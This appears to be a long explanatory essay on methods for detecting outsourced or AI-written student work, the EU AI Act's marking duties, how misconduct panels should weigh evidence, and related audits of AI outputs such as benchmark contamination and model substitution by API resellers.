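In October 2026, OpenAI announced a narrower rollout of a watermark called textGrain. It was to reach ChatGPT users in the European Union over the following weeks (Sharma, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, 2026). OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" approaches such as SynthID (Slashdot, *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026). Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can choose whether to use it (Southern, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, 2026). Under that plan, ChatGPT essays by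 British or American students would at first carry no watermark, and neither would the output of an AI writing service that had not opted in.

Universities that want to check for watermarks also need access to the detectors. Anthropic's is in private preview, and educational organisations are among those that can apply to use it. OpenAI is starting with researchers, and its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Southern reports that editing can weaken the watermark, according to OpenAI's own tests. A misconduct panel would need to know a detector's error rate before relying on a result, and neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives one.

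A university that doesn't know which model a student used has to try one company's detector after another, and each adds false alarms. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of texts would together flag almost 10% of honest essays, if their errors were independent. If each wrongly flagged one text in 50,000, the combined rate would be about one in 5,000. Watermark detectors therefore need strict thresholds if universities use many of them together.

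Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to watermark reliably. Google's open-source release lets people who run these models add a watermark, but whoever runs the model controls how it picks words, so its developer can't guarantee that the text will carry one.

### Searching what the model wrote

A provider could also keep a copy of everything its models write and let universities search the collection. This would be a similarity check like Turnitin's, except that the collection would contain the original text that the chatbot gave the student.

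In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) stored 15 million texts from a language model and searched the collection for the originals of texts that another program had paraphrased. The search found between 80% and 97% of them, depending on the test, at a setting that wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts. At that setting, if 2% of submissions were AI-written and the search found 90% of those, about 65% of its matches would be correct.

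That result may not hold for a popular chatbot, whose collection would be far larger than 15 million texts. The more answers it contains, the more likely an honest essay is to resemble one by coincidence. Coursework increases this risk. If fifty students have asked the chatbot about the causes of the First World War, an honest essay on the subject may come close to one of its answers. The provider could show both texts to the panel, which could then judge whether the similarity went beyond the shared subject, as it can with an ordinary text match.

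Even a word-for-word match would not show who wrote the text first. A student might paste in a finished essay and ask for comments, and the chatbot might send it back with only a few commas corrected. The stored answer would match the submission almost perfectly, even though the student wrote the essay. The panel would need to see what the student had typed as well as what the chatbot replied.

The full conversation could also help show who asked for the text, which a watermark can't do. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. Provider records could link an answer to an account, but a student might share the account with a housemate, or a friend might have requested the essay and passed it on.

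The search would seriously compromise privacy. A company would have to keep every chatbot user's conversations, including those about an illness or a divorce, to catch a small number of students. Universities would also have to send the company their students' essays. A service that returned only "match" or "no match" would expose less, but then a panel could not read the two texts or see who had requested them.

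Searches of AI companies' records also have limited coverage. Each company can search only its own records, so a university would have to approach all of them, and no company receives a copy of the answers from a model running on a student's own laptop. Universities have no general service for these searches, and the European rules on marking AI content do not require one.

### Signed labels on files

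Content credentials are labels that record where a file came from. Anthropic attaches one to image files that Claude produces, using C2PA, an open standard that camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs also use. The label is part of the file's metadata, like the author name in a Word document. Anyone can change that name, but a content credential carries a digital signature that makes tampering detectable.

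To sign a file, the program calculates a short number from the file's contents, then uses a secret key to produce a signature from that number and the label. Checking software recalculates the number and tests the signature with the matching public key. The test fails if anyone has altered the contents or the label. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that the company issued the label for that file. Unlike a watermark, it does not depend on statistics.

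An AI company's label on a file proves only what the company recorded. Anthropic's free checker, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, can show that Claude may have made or processed a file, but not who created its content. A student who drew a diagram by hand and had Claude convert it to another format could get the same label as a student who had Claude draw it.

Content credentials are more useful for a design portfolio than for an essay. They are stored in a file's metadata, which is lost when someone copies the text, and Anthropic's checker does not examine text. Ordinary handling, such as re-saving, can also remove credentials from an image, so their absence does not show where the image came from.

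### The duty to mark AI text in Europe

Several companies introduced text watermarks in 2026 because of the EU AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as AI-generated or manipulated in a machine-readable form. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes two exceptions that matter for student work, one for systems that assist with standard editing and one for systems that do not substantially alter the user's input. A simple grammar checker would probably be exempt, but a program that rewrites whole paragraphs might not be.

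The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed that July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

A code of practice published in June 2026 sets out how to comply. Most content needs at least two kinds of marking, usually signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). The rule therefore covers almost any essay but excludes many short exam answers. The worked example above, with 200 tokens and a z of 4.2, shows that a text of about this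 length can carry a convincing mark if the model had enough freedom in its choice of words.

Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge. By 2 February 2027, they must make their detectors work together so that people no longer have to try each one. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, they could use a common system that sends a query to the right provider, or a readable sign in the content that identifies the detector to use. If they succeed, universities will be able to check an essay without guessing which chatbot the student used.

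Storing outputs for later comparison is optional. The law firm PLMJ says that the code considers such logging more suitable for text than fingerprinting (storing a compact description of a file), but considers neither sufficient on its own. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, criticised the code's second draft for leaving privacy concerns out of its most widely applicable marking measure, and wanted stronger requirements for open-weight models. These two aims can conflict, because a record that makes a text easier to trace may also make its writer easier to identify.

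The code is a voluntary way to meet the binding duty to mark content. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, 103 of them for the section on providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The Commission explains that companies that have not signed can comply by other means, which national authorities will assess case by case.

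The code's drafters did not claim that the technology was ready. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) points out that no single marking technique yet meets all of the Act's requirements for effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. She adds that detection from the content alone is not yet considered reliable enough, and that there are no common benchmarks, so companies will at first rely largely on their own tests. Universities therefore depend on figures from the companies whose products they are trying to detect.

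The Act also requires some users of AI to label text openly, but this duty is much narrower. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it generally applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Coursework that only a marker reads would normally fall outside it. The law can therefore require a chatbot's provider to watermark an essay but let the university decide whether the student must disclose how they used the chatbot.

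## Comparing the methods and combining their evidence

Each of these methods tests a different claim and has its own typical mistakes.

| Method | Claim it tests | What it needs in advance | Main false positive | Main miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The wording is not copied | A collection that includes the source | Quotations, references and stock phrases | Any newly written text | Staff time to read the matches |
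| Marker judgement | The work fits the course and the student | A marker who knows the course | A weak student who misread the question | Competent work that fits the task | Training and slower marking |
| Stylometry | The author of the earlier work wrote this too | Earlier work that the student really wrote | A student whose writing has changed | A ghostwriter who also wrote the earlier work | Collecting and checking earlier work |
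| Questioning | The student understands the work | Good questions, soon after submission | An anxious or forgetful author | A buyer who has studied the text | Examiners' time |
| Writing records | The student composed the text in this document | Recording from the first sentence | An author who drafted elsewhere and pasted | Reworded text and borrowed ideas | Students' privacy |
| AI-text detectors | A person chose the words | Training on similar texts | Plain or formulaic human prose | Human ghostwriters and edited AI text | Investigating the flags |
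| Watermarks | No marked AI model chose the words | A provider that marks its text and shares a detector | Permitted use, such as translation | Unmarked models and human ghostwriters | Dependence on the providers |

These methods were tested on different samples, so their accuracy figures can't be used to rank them. For instance, the keystroke program that was right 99% of the time only had to recognise people who copied openly, whereas the trained markers judged assignments that companies had written to pass as students' own. To rank the methods fairly, researchers would have to test all of them on the same submissions.

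### Likelihood ratios

A panel usually has several pieces of evidence about one student and has to decide what they add up to. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of each piece. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the student outsourced the work, divided by the probability of seeing it if they did not. For a flag from a trained marker, with 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}} = \frac{0.82}{0.13} \approx 6.3$$

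The panel multiplies the ratio by the odds that the essay was outsourced, which are the chance that it was divided by the chance that it was not. If 5% of submissions are outsourced, the odds before anyone reads the essay are 5 to 95, or 0.053. The marker's flag raises them to about 0.33, which is a probability of 0.33/1.33, or 25%. The formula for predictive value gives the same answer, but odds make it easier to add more evidence. A second, independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 10 raises the odds to 3.3 and the probability to 77%.

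Evidence in the student's favour has a ratio below 1. If the trained marker sees nothing suspicious, for instance, the ratio is 0.18/0.87, or about 0.2.

The second item adds much less if it largely repeats the first. Suppose a colleague reads the same essay and notices the same irrelevant theories. An honest student who misread the question would have made both markers suspicious, so the colleague's opinion might have an added ratio of only 1.5. The probability would then rise from 25% to 33% rather than to 77%.

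| Evidence | Starting at 0.4% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker's flag | 2.5% | 25% | 41% |
| Flag and an independent item (ratio 10) | 20% | 77% | 88% |
| Flag and an overlapping item (added ratio 1.5) | 4% | 33% | 51% |

*Probability that the work was outsourced. The ratios for the second items are invented.*

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence, and it should reflect the share of submissions that are outsourced, not the share of students who outsource work. TEQSA's *Good Practice Note* (2026) cites surveys of more than 10,000 students each, in which 7 to 12% of students had engaged in contract cheating, including unpaid help. If a panel used those surveys to start near 10%, the overlapping evidence in the last row would lead it to think outsourcing slightly more likely than not, when the true probability could be 4%.

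### Why two programs may count as one

A style comparison and an AI-text detector provide overlapping evidence. Only the style comparison uses the student's earlier work, but both examine the wording of the same submission, and many tools of both kinds measure the same features, such as common words and grammatical patterns. Zeng and Nini suspected that two of their authorship programs were partly responding to general signs of machine writing, which AI-text detectors are designed to detect.

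Both programs can also raise false alarms for the same reason, such as heavy use of a grammar tool or a second-language student's rapid improvement in English.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 8% of honest ones, a ratio of 10. Many of the honest essays that a style comparison has already flagged may have been heavily edited, so the detector might flag 50% of the honest essays in that group. If it flags 75% of the AI-written essays in the same group, the ratio there is only 1.5. A university could find the actual rates only by running both programs on the same essays. Until it does, it should not multiply their published accuracies together.

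Evidence that doesn't come from the text itself, such as login records or dated drafts, is more likely to be independent. But one borrowed laptop can explain both an unexpected author name and an unfamiliar version of Word.

### From suspicion to finding

Awdry (2026) describes three roles in the TEQSA publication *Role-specific guide to promoting academic integrity, and managing and investigating academic misconduct*. A marker reports a concern, an investigator gathers evidence and writes a neutral report, and a decision-maker or panel reaches a finding. Some institutions combine these roles. Awdry tells markers that a concern does not prove a case and that an AI-text detector's result should never be the only evidence.

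Suppose a trained marker's flag puts the chance that an essay was outsourced at 25%. Sources differ on who should speak to the student first. Evans and Levine stress the value of a preliminary discussion with the staff member who suspects the student. Rogerson wants such conversations to happen before marks are released, because students who receive a mark may assume the work has passed and appeal a later penalty. TEQSA prefers trained investigators to markers. An early conversation could clear up a misunderstanding in ten minutes, but a marker without investigative training might reveal the evidence before anyone has recorded the student's own account.

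TEQSA advises investigators to collect a formal opinion from an academic, activity logs from the university's learning platform, file data and an analysis of the references. It also recommends looking across the student's whole degree, because students who cheat undetected may do so again. A wide search can find a pattern that isn't visible in one essay, but it will also find more coincidences. If an investigator checks 20 independent signals and each appears in 5% of honest students' records, 64% of honest students will have at least one. The investigator's report should therefore include the checks that found nothing.

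In this example, the file names an author nobody recognises. If that has a ratio of 10, the probability rises to 77%.

TEQSA's interview template starts with open questions about how the student researched and wrote the assignment, including which computer and software they used. The interviewer asks about the name in the file only after that. A student who has just described working on their own laptop can't easily attribute the name to a borrowed one. But suppose this student says at the start that they used a housemate's laptop, and the housemate's name matches the one in the file. An honest student who borrowed that laptop would have produced the same file, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 1 and the probability returns to 25%.

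The student then supplies dated drafts. If 60% of honest students could produce drafts like these, but 10% of students who had outsourced their work could, the ratio is 1/6 and the probability falls back to about 5%. A panel that ignored the student's explanation and drafts would still put the probability at 77%.

The OIA's *Casework note* on AI complaints says that the burden of proof is on the university. It suggests that the university explicitly ask the student for notes and drafts, and that it share all the evidence, including detector reports, before a meeting. It also suggests considering whether a disability or a first language other than English could have made the student's writing look suspicious.

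Under the procedure in the University of Manchester's *Contract Cheating Toolkit*, staff can arrange a viva if they have a reasonable suspicion but no direct evidence. The student can then show that they did the reading and preparation, wrote the work and understand it. If the examiners accept this, they mark the work as usual and the case ends. If they still have doubts, the case goes to a disciplinary panel on which the examiner cannot sit. The viva alone cannot lead to a penalty.

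Many cases never need a hearing because the student admits what happened. The University of New South Wales developed an informal stage called "Courageous Conversations", in which staff explain their concerns in plain, sympathetic language and rule out the most serious penalty for students who are honest. TEQSA calls this approach highly effective and efficient. It spares students and staff a long process, but an innocent student who fears expulsion might accept a lighter penalty. An admission is therefore more convincing when it includes details, such as who wrote the essay and what it cost.

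### How sure a panel must be

Universities generally use the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, which requires misconduct to be more likely than not. To raise the probability of misconduct above 50%, the evidence must have a combined likelihood ratio of more than 19 if the starting probability is 5%, or about 250 if it is 0.4%.

A panel that upheld allegations when the probability of misconduct was just above 50% would be wrong in almost half of those cases, and the guidance often sets a higher standard. TEQSA and a University of Toronto tribunal both combine the balance of probabilities with "clear and convincing" evidence. Manchester tells its officers to establish that a breach is "not only probable, but highly probable". If "highly probable" meant 90%, raising a 5% starting probability to that level would require a likelihood ratio of 171. Awdry keeps to the balance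 of probabilities but wants stronger evidence when the possible penalty is more serious. A decision-maker could reasonably read these instructions as requiring a probability anywhere from 51% to 90%.

Panels rarely have measured ratios for the evidence in front of them, so an exact percentage in a decision would be misleading. The calculation is more useful as a check on reasoning, because a panel working through it has to consider how often an honest student would produce the same evidence and whether it has counted one fact twice.

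Awdry says a finding is justified if the evidence gives reasonable cause to think the student did not do the work, and if the student cannot answer questions about what it says and how it was produced. This is sensible when the initial evidence is strong. If that evidence is only a detector's flag, the case depends mostly on the interview, where honest students can forget details or become nervous.

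She also advises telling decision-makers about earlier misconduct only after they have reached a finding. This stops a panel from convicting a student on a weak case because of their reputation, though it excludes relevant information, since earlier cheating makes new cheating more likely. Earlier misconduct can still affect the penalty. According to TEQSA's *Detection*, the letter announcing the outcome must refer to the evidence that led to it, so that the student can see what decided the case.

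### Findings that failed on appeal

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a judge of New York's Supreme Court, Nassau County, annulled a finding against a first-year student in a support programme for students with conditions such as autism. His professor had reported him after Turnitin gave his essay an AI score of 100%. The student denied using AI and supplied results from two other detectors, both showing a 0% chance of AI writing. The university's academic integrity officer issued a finding against him and then rejected his appeal.

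The judge found that the officer had not considered the two other results, both clean, that the student had not had the adviser he was entitled to, and that an appeal to the original decision-maker was not meaningful. The professor had also sent an email that undermined the accusation. According to Newsday, Adelphi had argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also relied on his experience and the essay's content. The court did not decide which detector was right. The two clean results may also have been weak evidence, because if a detector misses half of all AI text, a clean result only about halves the odds that the text is AI-written.

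The OIA has upheld similar complaints. In one, a student with autism said that the university's detector had already flagged another of their essays, which the university had then accepted as their own work. If a detector tends to misclassify one person's writing, a second flag adds little evidence to the first. The OIA accepted that the panel had also examined the essay itself, but found that the panel had not properly considered the student's planning and notes, or shown the student all the earlier work it used for comparison. The university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

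Another case began with a Turnitin flag and ended in findings of both AI use and collusion. The OIA accepted the collusion finding because the evidence showed the student had received more help than the proofreading policy allowed. It did not accept the AI finding. The panel thought the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but according to the viva transcript, the student had said only that they used Google to find synonyms. The university had also failed to ask for drafts, which its own procedures required, or to consider whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

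Mistakes like these can happen without a detector. In the case of the two identical essays, the OIA found that the panel had questioned student B about statements made by student A. The panel also wrongly believed that academic staff had already decided student B could not have written the essay.

Findings based on stronger evidence or fairer procedures have withstood challenges. In *Fisher v New York Univ* (2026), the Supreme Court, New York County, upheld the dismissal of a nursing student after the university concluded that someone else had completed his exams in several courses. The university had reviewed computer records, notified him of the allegations and heard his appeal. The OIA also rejected a complaint from a student who had told examiners in a viva about undeclared AI use in a dissertation.

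In *Yang v. Neprash*, a Minnesota court dismissed an expelled PhD student's complaint, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The professor had not used a detector, but thought that the exam answers did not fit the student's earlier style and contained ideas from outside the course. Those signs can mislead too. The court relied on the disciplinary process, in which the student received detailed notice, had an advocate and could present evidence. Courts in such cases mainly review whether a university acted fairly and rationally, so their decisions provide little evidence of a method's accuracy.

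Appeals can't show how often universities get it wrong either. The OIA receives few complaints about AI, and suggests that students with light penalties may be less likely to complain. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software*. A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" and said that around a quarter of referrals were dismissed after investigation. That doesn't mean the other three quarters were correct. Students can also wait a long time to be cleared. One nursing student waited six months with "results withheld" on her transcript while she was applying for jobs.

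### Checking everyone or only suspects

A university can question every student or only those whom markers suspect. In the earlier example, trained markers flagged 165 of 1,000 submissions, including 41 of the 50 that were outsourced. Suppose a 20-minute viva has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and its errors are independent of the markers'.

| | Suspects only | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Students questioned | 165 | 1,000 |
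| Examiners' time | 55 hours | 333 hours |
| Students with outsourced work who fail | 33 | 40 |
| Honest students who fail | 25 | 190 |
| Share of failures that are outsourced | 57% | 17% |

*The viva's accuracy is invented for illustration.*

Questioning only suspected students takes a sixth of the time and produces far fewer false alarms than questioning everyone, but it misses seven more outsourced essays. Manchester calls vivas for every assignment impractical and keeps them for investigations. But if markers are quicker to suspect students who write in a second language, those students will face most of the questioning and false accusations.

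The case for questioning everyone is much stronger when the viva counts towards the mark. The 190 honest students who do badly then lose some marks for a poor explanation, and nobody accuses them of cheating. The university doesn't have to decide who wrote the essay unless it has some other reason to doubt the student did.

As a compromise, a university could question students about a random 10% of submissions. A student who outsources two assignments would then have a 19% chance of being questioned about at least one of them, and a student who outsources forty would have an almost 99% chance. Random selection therefore works best against those who cheat most, and it doesn't depend on a marker's suspicions.

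### Redesigning or supervising assessment

Some researchers think universities should put less effort into policing finished work. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, another TEQSA publication, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) argue that detecting AI use with certainty is "all but impossible". They see three alternatives: allow AI within set limits, design tasks in which AI makes no difference to whether students demonstrate the required learning, or supervise students directly. They warn that allowing any AI use usually means allowing it for the whole task.

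A university could make the change in each course unit separately or across the degree as a whole. It can quickly introduce a requirement that students pass at least one supervised task in every unit, and teachers keep control of their own courses. But dozens of tasks then need secure conditions, and every unit coordinator has to know how to provide them.

A degree-wide system needs fewer supervised tasks, placed at points where students must show what they have learned so far. For example, a degree with 24 units might have eight substantial supervised assessments instead of 24 smaller ones. Lodge and colleagues consider this the most comprehensive response, but it requires a large initial investment and continuing coordination between teachers. It suits professional degrees with a fixed sequence better than degrees where students choose most of their units. A university can combine the two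 approaches, for instance by planning assessment jointly within each major and keeping supervised tasks in the other units.

Curtin University in Australia switched off Turnitin's AI detection on 1 January 2026 and does not permit third-party detectors. Teachers can ban AI in supervised assessments, but Curtin advises against bans elsewhere because staff cannot reliably detect its use.

Lodge and colleagues warn that a return to timed exams, which are familiar and easy to secure, may reduce the variety and realism of assessment and worsen existing inequities. A three-hour exam can't test whether a student can spend a month finding sources and revising an argument. The blog needednowlt also lists threats to equity and limited validity among the concerns about dividing assessment into "secure" and "open" tasks. Supervised projects, practical demonstrations and oral presentations can test a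 wider range of skills, but they take more staff time and would be especially hard to arrange in fully online degrees.

Redesigning assessments without supervising them offers less protection. TEQSA's *Good Practice Note* warns that assessment design is "not a silver bullet", because students can buy reflective journals, online presentations and whole dissertations. It still advises against reusing old assignments unchanged, setting unsupervised online tests that count towards the mark, and giving take-home tasks with a single correct answer. It also argues that a small minority of students will stop cheating only if they face serious consequences and a high chance of detection.

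Supervised work can also help investigators. According to the *Good Practice Note*, a student who does much worse in identity-checked exams than in unsupervised assignments may have outsourced the assignments, though some honest students do badly in exams. Supervision doesn't always prevent cheating, however. Awdry's list of evidence includes reports of wearable cheating devices in exam rooms, and the dismissed nursing student's case was about exams.

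## Checking the substance of AI output

People who audit AI systems also have to judge work they did not see being done. They want to know whether a model's research ideas are new, whether its test scores reflect real ability, and whether a paid service runs the model it advertises. Many of their checks compare wording or style, so they can miss a false claim about the substance, as a text similarity check misses a bought essay.

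### Borrowed ideas

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, the source of the earlier example of a reworded research proposal, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science asked 13 experts to look for borrowed ideas in 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote 36 of them as new proposals on the experts' own subjects. The other 14 were examples that two earlier research teams had published to demonstrate their AI research systems.

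The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, then emailed the researchers who wrote the source papers to ask whether they agreed. Those researchers confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The total was 18, or 36%, including cases in which the researchers could not be reached.

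The reworded proposal from the earlier example used "resonance graph" in place of the published paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", but the technical approach was the same. Turnitin did not find the source of any document with a confirmed score of 4 or 5.

Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o reword 480 published papers as proposals, to see where automatic checks go wrong. Two language models detected about 89% of the copies when given the source, but 51% and 69% when they had to find it in an academic database. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the source rather than detecting the resemblance. The test contained no original proposals, so it can't measure how often the models would wrongly flag original work.

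The experts' accusations are open to dispute because Gupta and Pruthi had told them to presume plagiarism. The published scores imply that the experts originally gave 24 documents a 4 or 5, and that source authors replied about 18 of these and supported the accusation for 12. The source authors lowered four scores by two points or more. If they had also replied about the other six documents and supported two-thirds of those accusations, the total would be 16 documents, or 32%. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate could be higher because the experts had limited time to search.

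Experts in an earlier study, who had no reason to suspect plagiarism, rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi's experts gave scores of 4 or 5 to two of the four examples published from that study. This resembles the difference between markers who were looking for bought essays and markers who were not. But Gupta and Pruthi's experts examined no human proposals, so their study does not show that AI borrows more than people do. Newer models may do better or worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

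### Test questions in the training data

Developers measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. If the training data contains those questions, the model may have memorized the answers, and its score will overstate its ability. Developers call this contamination. To prevent it, they use text matching on a much larger scale, searching the training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that also occur in a benchmark.

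*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a current filter for finding benchmark questions in training data. The filter indexes the eight-token runs in each question and searches the training data for them. It extends each match token by token to measure the full overlap. Rare runs count for more than common ones, and short questions have to match more closely than long ones. The developers then remove the matching documents.

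A reworded question can pass such a filter easily. Here are two versions of an invented one:

- A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in a day?
- Every morning a bakery shifts a dozen loaves, then doubles that number after lunch. What is its daily total?

The answer to both versions is 36. The original contains 16 overlapping runs of eight words, but the two versions do not share even two consecutive words. The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their filter will not find paraphrased or translated questions. They also report that contamination is rare in all their data, but this can only refer to contamination that the filter can find.

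As with shingles, run length involves a trade-off. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) notes that many sentences in the SST-2 benchmark have fewer than eight words, so an eight-word filter could never match them. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a compromise: a filter that looks for shared 13-word runs, ignoring those on a permitted list, and also measures the proportion of seven-word runs that a text shares with a test question.

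Some researchers report the result as a percentage, much like a similarity score. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes every 50-character string that starts at a new word in a question and calculates the share that appears in the training data. It labels a question "clean" below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% and "dirty" from 80%. A completely reworded question would score close to zero and count as clean.

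*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) compared ways of finding reworded benchmark questions in training data. N-gram matching missed more of them than the other methods did. Embedding search, which compares passages by meaning, flagged many that were only similar, even with a high similarity threshold. The most accurate method used embeddings to find the training passages closest to each question, then had a language model judge whether any of them was a rewording of it. Some developers have since added embedding search to their filters, and the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes one example.

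Even with a better search, an auditor has to decide which matches should count. A model trained on the bakery version has probably seen the answer to the baker question. If the bakery had sold 15 loaves each morning instead, training on that version would be ordinary practice, like a student working through last year's exam. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by writing new questions after the model's training has finished, but later models may train on those too.

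### The right words and the wrong finding

Overlap can mislead in the other direction when it serves as a measure of quality. Researchers have long scored AI summaries by counting the words or short phrases they share with a summary written by a person. Suppose a reference summary of a medical trial reads:

"The new drug reduced deaths among older patients but did not reduce hospital stays."

An AI system writes summary A, "The new drug did not reduce deaths among older patients but reduced hospital stays." Another writes summary B, "Fewer elderly people died on the treatment, though they spent no less time in hospital."

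| | Words also in the reference | Word pairs also in the reference | Findings correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 14 of 14 (100%) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 0 of 2 |
| Summary B | 2 of 15 (13%) | 0 of 14 (0%) | 2 of 2 |

*An invented example.*

Summary A uses exactly the same words as the reference but reverses both findings. Summary B is accurate, but an overlap score would rank it far below A. Comparing embeddings would probably raise B's score, but it might not lower A's much, since A is about the same drug, patients and outcomes as the reference.

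A better approach, shown in the last column, is to list the claims in the summary and check each one. That takes longer, and somebody has to decide what the claims are. It also shows only whether the summary agrees with the reference. If the reference misreports the trial, a summary that repeats the mistake will pass every check, so an auditor who wants to know what happened to the patients has to look at the trial data.

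### Paying for one model and getting another

The closest parallel to contract cheating is a company secretly replacing the AI model a customer chose with another. Businesses and researchers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send a prompt to the company's computers and receive the answer. The customer chooses a model by name and sees only text. The company could save money by running a cheaper model under the same name, and the text would not match any earlier document.

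Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Researchers had used them for 187 papers, often because the official services were expensive or unavailable where they lived. The team tested eight models from each of three popular resellers. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of the questions right through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

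The team used LLMmap to identify the models. This program sends chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 services (46%) matched the wrong model. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, and two resellers' GPT-5 looked like GLM-4. Both are small models that anyone can download.

The team then tested the method on six services it had set up, three honest and three with a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven. But the test covered only three kinds of substitution, all modelled on what the team had already found, and real resellers may run a genuine model in unusual ways. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a conclusion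 about which model is running but does not prove it, and does not show what the reseller intended.

Checks of a model's identity and of its quality can also give different results. LLMmap recognised all three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash as the right model, even though its medical scores had collapsed. The small Qwen model scored almost as well as the real GPT-4o-mini on a test of advanced science, 42.9% against 44.6%, and fell far behind only on competition mathematics. A customer who ran only the science test would probably not have noticed the difference.

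### How close a substitute can come

Writing style can reveal some AI model substitutions but not others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a trained classifier distinguished different models' writing with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of the same family with about 80%. Cai, Shi and colleagues then tried the same approach on compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely and are cheaper to run. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

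Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much either. The output may name the model's family or developer, but when Cai and colleagues asked for details such as size, fewer than 5% of the answers were correct. The provider's instructions to the model can also affect the answer.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) takes a more general approach. It compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from a trusted copy of the advertised model, and tests whether both could have come from the same source, so the tester doesn't have to guess which substitute to look for. Cai and colleagues found that the test lost its power when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version. They also note that two honest companies can run the same model differently enough to fail the test.

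*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes tests that could distinguish some services offering the same model at different levels of precision, in one case perfectly. The services came from different companies, so the tests may have detected other differences in how the companies ran the model. This may explain why the finding seems to contradict the results on compressed models. A customer who used such a test would risk accusing an honest provider.

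*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that tries to allow for honest differences. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the service, in much the same way as a perplexity detector. The score for one answer is

$$z = \frac{\text{surprise of the answer} - \text{surprise expected from the advertised model}}{\text{standard deviation of that surprise}}$$

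An honest company may use different settings, which tends to shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore first adjusts the copy's temperature, which controls how often it picks unlikely words, until the batch's scores centre on zero. An occasional answer from another model should still stand out. The auditor then counts the answers that score above 3 and flags the service if there are more of them than the copy produces under a range of ordinary settings.

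The researchers tested 26 services that they believed to be honest, and the method wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. They then simulated dishonest services by mixing in real answers from other models. The table shows how often the method detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, a recent downloadable model, using 200 requests.

| Substitute | Detected when it wrote 10% of answers | Detected when it wrote 25% |
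|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 7% |

*Results from API-TAIL, with each service's default settings.*

The last two rows are for the same model, an earlier release of the advertised one, so how a company runs a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it uses. Doubling the number of requests did not help in the last case. Stylometry can similarly miss a ghostwriter who happens to write like the student. Researchers had to assume that students had written their own earlier essays, and the API-TAIL team likewise had to rely on documentation and a short test to judge which services were honest.

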